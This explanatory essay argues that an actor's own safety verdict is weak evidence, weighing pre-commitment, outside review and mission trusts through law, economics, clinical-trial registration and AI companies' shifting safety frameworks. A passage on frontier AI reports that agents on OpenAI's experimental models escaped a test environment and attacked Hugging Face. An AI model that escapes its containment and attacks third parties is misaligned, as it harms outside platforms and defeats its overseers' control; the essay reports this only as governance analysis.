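# Pre-commitment, independent review and mission trusts as safeguards in high-stakes projects

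## Why an actor's own verdict on its project is weak evidence

Self-certification is an actor's own declaration that its work is safe, lawful or true to its mission, which others accept without an outside check. Most of it is harmless, and daily life depends on it. It becomes a problem in projects that can hurt many people and that reward those who run them, because the people who want to go ahead are often the ones who declare it safe to do so. Boeing has certified parts of its own aircraft, laboratories have vouched for their own experiments, and AI companies test their own models for dangerous abilities. Societies have tried safeguards such as binding commitments made in advance, outside review before a step is taken, and trusts or foundations with a legal duty to a mission. All of these are based on the suspicion that an actor's own verdict is weak evidence. That suspicion needs an argument,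 because it is easy to assert and in some settings wrong.

The legal maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa* holds that no one should be judge in their own case. In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2012) identifies Justinian's Roman law code as its classic statement and Bonham's Case of 1610 as its leading English precedent. In that case, the judge Edward Coke held that a college of physicians with power to punish unlicensed doctors could not be "judges, ministers, and parties" at once.

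The best-known political version comes from James Madison, in *The Federalist 10*, a newspaper essay of November 1787 supporting the proposed US Constitution. Madison wrote that a man may not judge his own cause because his interest "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably ...". Since he considered bias certain and corruption only likely, the rule applies even to honest people. He thought groups were even less fit to judge their own causes, because moral restraint weakens as more people combine. He also warned against relying on good leaders, because "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm".

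### The argument and its premises

Applied to a dangerous project, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The actor gains if the project goes ahead.
2. The actor knows things about the project that others do not.
3. If the project goes wrong, most of the harm falls on others.
4. So the actor has reason to declare the project safe whether or not it is, and others will struggle to catch a false or mistaken declaration.
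5. A declaration that would come either way carries little information.

Most companies stand to gain from their projects, but they also have something to lose. A firm that sells a dangerous product may later face lawsuits and lose customers, which gives it a motive to check the product. Vermeule gives the example of early rounds in local tennis tournaments, where players call their own lines because referees cost too much. Each player calls the balls on her own side, so an unfair call invites one in return, and this threat keeps both players fairly honest. Vermeule considers the arrangement fragile because players have less future play to protect towards the end of a match, and they make more self-serving calls. Concern for reputation keeps people honest when they face many small tests in a row. A project whose failures are rare and enormous offers few such tests, and the first may come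 too late to prevent a disaster.

Knowing more is normally a reason to believe someone, and Vermeule points out that people with a stake in a decision also have the strongest incentive to inform themselves. An actor's private knowledge weakens its declaration only when the actor also stands to gain, because outsiders then cannot tell whether "safe" reflects what the actor knows or what it wants. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this position in AI, where public information rarely lets outsiders work out under what conditions a company ran a test, or whether it softened or held back bad results.

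The problem mostly goes away when the actor bears the harm itself. For example, nobody requires a climber to have her own rope certified after she has checked it. The problem remains for the largest dangers, even when they threaten the actor too. The staff of a laboratory that starts a pandemic will catch the disease along with everyone else, but they bear a small share of the harm and take a large share of the gain. Being exposed to the danger also restrains only people who believe in it.

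An honest but over-optimistic actor is probably more common than a dishonest one, and in some ways harder to deal with. Thomas Hobbes, whom Vermeule quotes, wrote that an arbitrator who stands to profit has taken "though an unavoidable bribe, yet a bribe". The arbitrator need not have sought the bribe or noticed it. The House of Lords took the same view in 1852, when it held that Lord Cottenham's shares in a canal company disqualified him from deciding its dispute with a landowner, although nobody suggested that the shares had swayed him. Penalties for lying do not deter an optimist, because he believes what he says. Searching the files may not help either, because the internal memos will be as optimistic as the public statements. There may also be a selection effect inside organisations, if people who think a project too dangerous leave or decline to join. Unlike a liar, though, an optimist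 may change his mind if someone shows him better evidence.

### Two certifiers compared

Some arithmetic makes "weak evidence" more exact. The figures are invented for illustration, and no study lies behind them. Suppose that 10% of projects are unsafe. A self-certifier passes 99% of safe projects and 80% of unsafe ones. An outside reviewer passes 95% of safe projects and 20% of unsafe ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a project is unsafe once it has passed:

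P(unsafe | pass) = P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe) ÷ [P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe) + P(pass | safe) × P(safe)]

For the self-certifier this is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.891), and for the reviewer 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.855). Out of 1,000 projects:

| | Self-certifier | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, out of 900 safe projects | 891 | 855 |
| Passes, out of 100 unsafe projects | 80 | 20 |
| Chance that a passed project is unsafe | about 8.2% | about 2.3% |

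Before certification, the chance that the project is unsafe is 10%. A pass from the self-certifier lowers it only to 8.2%. Yet the self-certifier gives the right verdict in 911 cases out of 1,000, against 935 for the reviewer, so a company could truthfully advertise a record nearly as good as the reviewer's. The strength of a pass as evidence depends on how much more likely a safe project is to pass than an unsafe one. The self-certifier passes 99% of safe projects and 80% of unsafe ones, a ratio of about 1.2. The reviewer passes 95% of safe projects and 20% of unsafe ones, a ratio of 4.75.

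An actor that calls its own project dangerous, however, deserves at least as much belief as an outsider who says the same. The self-certifier turns down only 29 projects, of which 20 (about 69%) are unsafe, while the reviewer turns down 125, of which 80 (64%) are unsafe.

The reviewer stops 60 more unsafe projects than the self-certifier does, but also 36 more safe ones. Society as a whole is better off with the reviewer if the harm from one unsafe project is more than 0.6 times the benefit of one safe project. An actor that takes all of the benefit and bears 5% of the harm would rather certify itself until the harm reaches twelve times the benefit. This difference comes only from how the benefit and harm are divided, so even an actor with no bias about the facts might choose the laxer check.

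These results depend on the assumption that the actor passes 80% of unsafe projects. An actor that used its inside knowledge honestly and passed only 5% of them would leave a risk of about 0.6% after a pass, much lower than the risk after a pass from the outside reviewer. Some actors may be this careful, but outsiders cannot tell which ones. If half of all actors are this careful and the other half pass 80%, an outsider who hears an actor call its project safe should put the risk at about 4.6%. Careful actors are therefore trusted less than they deserve because of the others, which gives them their own reason to want an outside check.

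### The case for letting the actor decide

Vermeule's essay makes a good case against the maxim. He calls it a "misleading half-truth" because impartiality competes with other things worth having. Using impartial deciders takes money and time, and they often know less. An institution may lose its independence if it depends on others to judge its affairs, and officials may lose the energy that comes from a personal stake. American law therefore often breaks the rule. Federal judges rule on motions to disqualify themselves, partly because a second judge would have to learn the case from scratch. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors, bring charges against them and then decide the charges. Sometimes no impartial party is available. James Landis, who defended the regulatory agencies of the 1930s, argued that judges would bring the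 prejudices of an earlier generation to the agencies' cases.

Vermeule concludes that it is never enough to point out that someone is judging their own cause. One also has to ask whether the conflict is avoidable and whether avoiding it would do more good than harm. Other protections may also work with fewer drawbacks. For example, the US Constitution lets each house of Congress expel its own members, but only by a two-thirds vote.

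Vermeule's argument shows that an actor's bias doesn't by itself mean an outsider must decide. It does much less to undermine the claim that the actor's verdict is weak evidence. Vermeule never denies that interested parties favor themselves; he argues that this bias is sometimes worth tolerating. The public can let the actor decide without treating its verdict as proof. His examples also come mostly from public offices, which are watched by voters, rival branches and higher courts. A private project that keeps its results confidential has fewer observers, so the case for adding one is stronger.

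### Drift, abuse and two kinds of outside check

A safeguard may have to deal with either of two failures, which call for different measures. Mission drift occurs when a project gradually moves away from its stated purpose, usually under commercial or competitive pressure, without any single decision to abandon that purpose. Abuse of power occurs when those who control a project deliberately use its resources for their own ends, against its purpose or other people's rights.

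Suppose a research institute promises six months of testing before every release. It cuts this to five because a rival is close, then to three because the last round found nothing, and some years later it tests for a week. Nobody ever decided to give up testing. During this kind of drift, the staff can sincerely report that each release resembles the last one, and a reviewer who compares each step only with the step before will agree with them. The reviewer needs to compare current practice with the original promise. Now suppose the director uses the institute's systems to spy on his critics. This is a deliberate act by an identifiable person at a particular time, and comparison with an earlier promise is less useful against him than access to the records and the power to remove him.

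Outside checks include independent authentication and pre-review. In independent authentication, an outside party confirms that a specific claim by the actor is true. In pre-review, someone other than the actor examines a step before the actor takes it, with power to advise on it, delay it or forbid it. An accountant who confirms that a company holds the cash it reports has authenticated a claim, but she has no say in how the company spends the money. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments much like authentication, as evaluations that confirm safety claims or add evidence to them.

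Even if an outsider confirms that a model refused 98% of harmful requests in a test, releasing it may still be reckless because of dangers the test left out. A reviewer with the power to delay the release can insist on testing for those dangers, but a reviewer who takes the actor's data on trust has no verified facts on which to base a decision. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would go beyond authenticating claims, since auditors would also judge a company's practices against outside standards and could set their own criteria. The auditors would still only produce a report, and someone else would have to act on it.

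### Rule, facts and authority

Pre-commitment means limiting one's own later choices because one expects to be tempted to choose badly. For example, a project can decide in advance not to launch if a test result is above a certain limit. But someone still has to determine the result. If the actor does this itself, it is again certifying its own project, and an optimistic actor is likely to conclude that the result is just under the limit.

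Independent review provides an assessment of the project, but without a rule fixed beforehand, the actor can receive the reviewer's finding and decide, with the launch date in mind, that it is tolerable. Even a firm rule and a good reviewer don't settle who may change the rule or dismiss the reviewer.

Trusts and foundations place some of the authority over a project, such as the power to appoint directors, with people who owe a fiduciary duty. This is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else or for a stated purpose. The arrangement matters most against abuse, because a promise that a person can cancel himself will not stop him if he means to misuse the project.

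The argument against self-certification also applies to trustees, because they judge their own performance and get much of their information about the project from its managers. Vermeule remarks that someone with a stake in the outcome may have to be in charge. A fiduciary duty limits what trustees may lawfully do, provided that somebody has the right to take them to court. But they still need facts from outside the project to judge whether a test was sound, as much as anyone else does.

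Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are the current case. They profit from releases, hold most of the evidence about their models and share the risks with everybody else. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) reports that much of the safety testing still takes place inside the companies. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and states that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. No court has tested the allegations.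 The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports OpenAI's reply that it had published both its own technical report and an independent one, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. All three safeguards already exist in this industry in some form. Companies publish safety commitments, a nonprofit controls OpenAI and a trust has a role in governing Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on the day of the lawsuit, announced that four outside organisations would begin work inside the company. One of them, the evaluation group METR, needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before it could publish its June report on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026).

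## Pre-commitment and what makes it bind

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go. When he does beg, they follow his earlier order. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) writes that he often asks his graduate students how the crew know which Ulysses to trust, since the order and the plea come from the same captain.

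The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, describes the problem that pre-commitment addresses. A person has to make a decision at a definite moment, when he will want something different from what he wants now, and he would settle the matter now if he could. Ordinary changes of mood don't count, as when a traveller expects to enjoy the late film and books a hotel room with a television. The problem arises when he expects to want the film but wishes he wouldn't, and so asks for a room without one.

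Such a person often needs a helper. Schelling asks whether a friend who has promised to restrain him should still do so if he later releases the friend from the promise. Most people would hold on to a drunk man's car keys. But the earlier preference is not always the wiser one, and Schelling warns that he is not an impartial judge of these cases, because he writes only when he is awake and "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented".

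The political theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of pre-commitment with his book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). *Ulysses Revisited* (online edition, 2009), a chapter of his later book, lists the ways in which people bind themselves: they remove an option, make it more expensive, delay access to it, or keep themselves from knowing about it. According to Seneca, Julius Caesar used the last method after winning the civil war, when he found letters that other Romans had written to his enemy Pompey and burned them to avoid becoming angry.

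Elster at first applied the idea to whole societies too, but later thought he had taken it too seriously. *Ulysses Unbound* (online edition, 2009) examines the common view that a people adopts a constitution to protect itself from its own unwise decisions. His friend, the historian Jens Arup Seip, had objected that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. A majority that expects to lose the next election, for example, may write its favorite policies into the constitution. The objection applies to companies too. Directors who sign a safety promise may be binding their successors, or hoping to bind their competitors. Binding successors can still be useful, because they may be the ones who face the temptation. But the successors never agreed to the promise, so they have less reason to feel bound by it and will look for ways out.

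### Plans that stop being best

Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses the traditional claim that pre-commitment is a calm decision made to prevent impassioned ones. This fits Ulysses better than it fits an executive, who may calmly break a promise because keeping it is no longer worthwhile. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a well-informed planner who wants the best for everyone can face this problem. It does not depend on conflict between citizens either, since it arises even in a society of identical households, as Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*.

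One of their examples is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there and the government spends nothing on dams. So the government announces that it will not protect any houses on the plain. But if people build anyway, protecting them becomes the best policy. People foresee this and build, and the government then pays for the dams. It never changes its goals or makes a mistake about the facts.

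The mathematics shows what goes missing. Let S be society's welfare, x₁ and x₂ people's choices in two periods, and π₂ the government's policy in the second period. A government that waits and then chooses the best π₂ will satisfy

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could fix π₂ at the start would satisfy

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The policy people expect affects what they do beforehand, such as whether they build houses. A government free to choose again later ignores this effect, because by then the houses have either been built or not. Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if it is the best choice at each date given what has already happened. The consistent policy is usually worse than the one the government would have wanted to bind itself to at the start.

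Suppose a company promises to halt a project if it fails a safety test, and the government decides not to regulate the company because of that promise. If the project then fails the test, the company already has what it wanted from the promise. Its remaining reasons to halt are the danger itself, most of which falls on other people, and whatever it would lose by breaking its word.

### The cost of breaking a promise

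Schelling's earlier work was about making that loss large enough. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he just says he won't go higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Breaking his word would now gain him less than $4,000, because he would be paying more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. The forfeit is larger than that gain, so the seller can believe him. Even if the forfeit might not be collected, the bet would still work as long as the chance of collection was above 80%.

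More generally, a promise holds against an actor who weighs only costs and gains if

d × e × L > G,

where d is the chance that outsiders discover a breach, e the chance that a penalty follows once they have, L the size of the penalty and G the gain from breaking the promise. Conscience adds to the left-hand side for some people. The values that count are the actor's own estimates, so a penalty that the actor doesn't expect will not deter it.

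Schelling also saw how the bet could fail. The seller can go to the third party and offer him a small sum to cancel it. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so he may well accept. Schelling suggests betting with many people at once, because it would cost too much to find them all and buy them off. The point matters for any promise with an exit. If the actor can get out of the promise at a cost of A, it will never pay more than A, and the condition becomes

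min(d × e × L, A) > G.

In a hypothetical example, a company has promised not to sell a product until it passes a safety test. Selling it early would bring in an extra $50 million, but the penalty for breaking the promise is $200 million.

| Situation | Chance of penalty (d × e) | Cost of the cheapest way out | Gain | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders rarely see test results, and the company helps to decide what counts as a breach | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | $40m | $50m | No |
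| The company must publish test results | 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% | $72m | $50m | Yes |
| A rival's launch then doubles the gain | 36% | $72m | $100m | No |
| An outside judge now rules on breaches | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | $162m | $100m | Yes |
| The company may rewrite the promise, at the price of $5m in bad publicity | 81% | $5m | $100m | No |

The third row shows a common way for promises to fail. People set the penalty when the temptation to break the promise is small, but the promise matters most once that temptation has grown. In the last row, the company has a cheaper way to escape the promise, so the published results, the judge and the large penalty no longer matter.

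### Five parts of a promise that binds

Each term in the condition corresponds to something that a binding promise needs.

1. **A trigger that others can observe.** Outsiders can't discover a breach unless they can tell when the promise applies. Schelling advises tying a commitment to visible acts, even unimportant ones. A man who might kick a dog should face a small punishment for each step he takes towards it. Small steps with small penalties also help against mission drift, because a single limit set far away gives nobody a reason to object to the steps before it.
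2. **A specified action.** In 1950 the agency running the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not yet fixed the amounts that each country would otherwise receive. Nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and Schelling writes that the plan "suffered from implausibility".
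3. **A judge other than the promiser.** Triggers and actions always leave some room for interpretation, and an actor that settles the doubtful cases itself is back to self-certification.
4. **A penalty.** Schelling points out that a corporation benefits from its "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend to it or sign a contract with it otherwise. A contractor with no assets can't make a convincing promise to pay damages, however honest he is.
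5. **A hard route to amendment.** This keeps A high. At Yale, where Schelling taught, instructors could not change a course grade once it was on record, which protected them from students who might pressure them. A time lock on a bank vault protects the staff in a similar way.

A company might publish this promise: "We will not sell a product that fails our safety test. We may revise this policy at any time." The action is clear, and so is the trigger if the company publishes the test results. But the company judges its own compliance, faces no penalty for breaking the promise, and can remove it by editing a web page. In effect, it has promised only to do whatever it thinks best at the time. AI companies' safety frameworks can be judged the same way wherever the companies can revise them alone.

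A promise of this kind still has some value. It gives outsiders a dated text to compare with later versions, and the company may lose customers or staff if it weakens the text. Damage to reputation can be a strong penalty, but Schelling notes that it works only if the public can see both the original commitment and the outcome, so a company that keeps its test results secret has committed itself to very little.

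### Registered promises in medicine

Clinical trials offer unusually good evidence about pre-commitment because researchers in many of them have had to state in advance what would count as success. A heart trial can measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and many other outcomes. The usual 5% test gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one of them. With 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a false benefit is about 40%. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can therefore report a benefit even if the drug does nothing.

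A 1997 US law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers must name their primary (main) and secondary outcomes. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large randomised trials from before and after the change. The trials tested drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease in adults. Kaplan and Irvin included all such trials that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded between 1970 and 2012 and that met their criteria, including a direct cost above $500,000 a year. Researchers had registered their outcomes before publication for all 25 trials published from 2000 on, but for none of the 30 published earlier.

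| Result on the primary outcome | Before 2000 | 2000 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

The drop is too large to be luck (p = 0.0005), but registration may not be the cause. Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60% before and 64% after), so the drop is unlikely to be explained by a shift to comparing drugs with effective treatments, which would make a benefit harder to show. Industry funding, which 23 of the 25 later trials had, and journals' preference for positive findings would both push results towards benefit. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved so much that new treatments had less to add. The institute had also become more closely involved in running its trials.

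Other research adds to these doubts. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (2006) describes heart attack treatments, such as magnesium, whose apparent benefits shrank over time even though large trials were common in the field. In *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (2026), the share of fertility trials without a significant result rose from 3 of 5 in 2010–2015 to 9 of 12 in 2021–2025. Many major journals had required registration well before then, so something else may explain the rise, perhaps the larger size of the later trials, though there are too few trials to conclude much.

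The best evidence for registration comes from the later trials themselves. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If their researchers had been free to make that outcome the primary one, the success rate could have been about 48%, close to the earlier 57%. This shows that registration removed an opportunity many researchers would otherwise have had. It doesn't prove that earlier researchers switched outcomes, and Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish a cause.

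Registration supplies the first two parts of a binding promise, a public trigger and a specified action, but not a judge or a penalty. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when researchers must rely on journals for those. They read all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, and compared the reported outcomes with those in the protocol or register. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that allows researchers to change outcomes after a trial has begun if they say so and give reasons. The team therefore counted only undeclared changes as faults.

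Goldacre and colleagues found faults in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). Researchers had correctly reported 76% of primary outcomes and 55% of secondary ones, and they had added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying they were new. The 87% overstates the problem, since an omitted secondary outcome may not matter to the result. Still, 13 trials left out at least one primary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues did not measure whether the changes made treatments look better. An earlier review they cite found eight studies of that question, in which switching favored significant results in about half of the trials.

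The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, while *The Lancet* printed 80% of those it received, after an average delay of 150 days. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare a paper with its registration. The team had needed between one and seven hours per trial to do this. *JAMA*'s editors thought inaccurate registrations were more a matter for the people who oversee the registers.

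The trigger was observable in principle, but hardly anyone looked for it, and the journals that could have imposed a penalty mostly chose not to. The heart institute's trials may have done better because the institute paid for them and helped run them, which gave it the information and the power to insist. This is a guess, because the two studies measured different things.

### Data monitoring committees

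Medicine has a stronger arrangement for deciding whether to stop a trial early. Researchers running a long trial want to look at the results as they come in, both to protect patients and out of curiosity. But each look is another chance for a useless drug to appear to work. Five looks at the usual 5% level raise the chance of a false positive to about 14%. The researchers therefore write down in advance when they will look and how extreme the results must be each time to justify stopping. The limits for early looks are usually very strict.

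A data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians then applies the plan. Its members see the results for each treatment group, while the researchers and usually the sponsor do not. At each review, the committee compares the results with the plan's limits and recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. In 2002, for example, the committee monitoring a large American trial of hormone therapy recommended ending it about three years early, after the number of breast cancer cases crossed one of those limits.

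The stopping rule binds the researchers largely because, like Caesar with the letters, they cannot act on what they have not seen. They may be able to amend the rule during the trial, but without the results they don't know which amendment would help them. This safeguard takes little effort, and other projects could copy it wherever the people who write a rule can do without the results for a while.

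The arrangement has weaknesses. Committees usually only advise, and the sponsor makes the decision, although a sponsor that kept treating patients despite a warning of harm would have to answer to ethics boards and regulators. Sponsors also commonly pay the members. Stopping a trial early, even when that is the correct decision, can leave other questions unanswered. PREVENT, one of the trials that Kaplan and Irvin studied, tested a treatment to prevent repeated blood clots in the veins and ended early because the treatment was working. It showed no significant effect on deaths, and they note that it might have shown one if it had run to the end. Committee members are also supposed to use judgment, so they may recommend continuing after the results cross a limit. The limit is therefore a strong presumption that people without a stake in the trial can override.

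### When circumstances change

A rule that nobody can change may do harm when the facts turn out differently than expected. *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza, who admired the Persian kings for having no power to repeal established laws and cited chapter 6 of the Book of Daniel. But the story in that chapter illustrates the harm. Officials persuade King Darius to sign a decree designed to trap Daniel. The king spends a day looking for a way to save him, but can't alter the decree and has him thrown to the lions. Daniel survives by a miracle. The officials use an unchangeable rule to bind somebody else, as Seip would have expected.

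Constitutions raise the same difficulty over longer periods. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people now. Even in medicine, some editors who answered Goldacre and colleagues defended changes to planned outcomes on these grounds. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", and that researchers sometimes learn that their planned outcomes were poor ones.

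Plans can be wrong, which is a reason to allow amendments, as CONSORT already does, but a weak reason to allow secret ones. If researchers declare a change and explain it, readers can judge the reason for themselves.

Kydland and Prescott also wanted rules simple enough that everyone could see when a policymaker broke them, and procedures that made the rules difficult to change except in an emergency. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took effect only after two years. Such a delay works because many temptations are short-lived. If a company wants to drop a safety test to launch three months before a rival, an amendment that takes effect after six months won't help it. If the test is a bad one, the company can wait six months to drop it. Delay also reduces the need to decide, as Schelling's helper must, whether the earlier or the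 later preference is wiser, because a passing temptation will usually be gone before the change takes effect.

A waiting period can also do harm. Six months is a long time in a fast-moving field, and a safety rule can itself be dangerous, for instance if it forbids an urgent repair. Delaying only the changes that loosen a rule, and letting stricter ones take effect at once, would solve part of this problem. An emergency exception would solve more of it, but an actor that can declare the emergency itself will be tempted to do so whenever a rival is about to launch. An outside judge should therefore decide whether there is an emergency, just as one should decide whether the original trigger has been met.

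## How AI companies' safety promises have held

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. It is a pre-commitment, usually of the form "if a model can do this, we won't train or release it without that safeguard". Anthropic adopted one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Most of the dangers were hypothetical when the companies made these promises. In 2026 some of them became real and competition intensified, so there is now a record of how the promises have held.

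### How a safety framework works

The company first defines a threshold for each danger. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, one of OpenAI's two current frameworks, has three tiers for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the middle tier if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. The fixed year is a good idea because it keeps many small increases in help from adding up unnoticed.

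The company then tests the model. Nobody can safely let a novice try to build a weapon, so the tests measure related skills, such as how well the model troubleshoots a laboratory procedure. OpenAI says some tests can help show that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. The company combines the results with evidence from internal and outside experts to reach what it calls a "holistic judgment".

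Anthropic found it harder than it had expected to assess the risk from its models. In a post about its own framework, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish.

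Someone has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. OpenAI's older framework gives the task to an internal Safety Advisory Group. Both companies say they lean towards caution in doubtful cases, and OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

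Once a model crosses the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place, typically software that blocks dangerous requests and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company can also change the framework itself, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needs a regulator's consent to do so. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's trust. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework and presents important ones to a committee of the nonprofit's board.

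### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. This system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind, according to the original pledge quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The pause covered deployment as well as development, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), restated the pledge as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

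The pledge had some effect. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for weapons-related content. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025, and says the policy made this work a condition of launching new models.

Anthropic kept changing its safety policy, though. Anthropic (2026) reports on its page of past versions that it found a few lapses after the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and the new version extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In one area, its tests could not show that models were as far from a dangerous threshold as the policy required, and the new version dropped the required margin. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to have the tests for the next safety level ready by the time it developed models at the current one. In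 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some are good. A rushed test may be worse than a late one, and the few employees who could steal a model may add little to the risk that a novice builds a weapon. But in all these cases the company changed its promise to match its practice. A reader who compared each version only with the one before would have seen little to worry about.

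On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped the general pledge to pause.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also promises to publish safety goals and grade its own progress, and to issue a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It keeps a duty to delay in two situations, both of which involve models that could greatly speed up AI research:

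- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither duty covers a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. A leader's duty to delay applies while the leader can delay without losing much, and ends when a rival catches up. That duty is still worth having, because a pause does the most good when nobody else can build the dangerous model yet.

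### Was Anthropic right to drop it?

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It also argues that ambiguous test results make a weak public case for action and that the US government has shown little interest in safety rules. It adds that some of the safeguards it would need at higher levels may be impossible for one company to achieve alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition".

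Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred flexible responses to being tied "to the mast". The comparison with Ulysses better supports critics of the change. Anthropic could foresee competition in 2023, as Ulysses foresaw the Sirens, and a pledge to pause would matter most when pausing meant falling behind. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such commitment by an AI company worthless.

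Anthropic repealed the pledge through a procedure it had announced, and by its own account no pause was due at the time. That is different from secretly training a model in breach of the policy. But the difference is less of a comfort to people who joined the company, or trusted it more, because of the pledge. Like the people who build on the flood plain in Kydland and Prescott's example, they had already acted on what they expected.

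Anthropic has a good answer to the charge of bad faith. It had never fully defined the safeguards for its higher levels, so it could have kept the pledge and defined them loosely enough to comply easily. It considered doing this but decided it would defeat the purpose. Repealing the pledge openly at least gives outsiders something to object to. The argument about careless rivals is also sound up to a point, but any company can use it, and most companies probably believe that they are the careful one.

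Anthropic published four more versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* by July 2026, and not all of them loosened it. Version 3.2 let the company's trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where no duty to delay applies, which commits it only to considering a pause.

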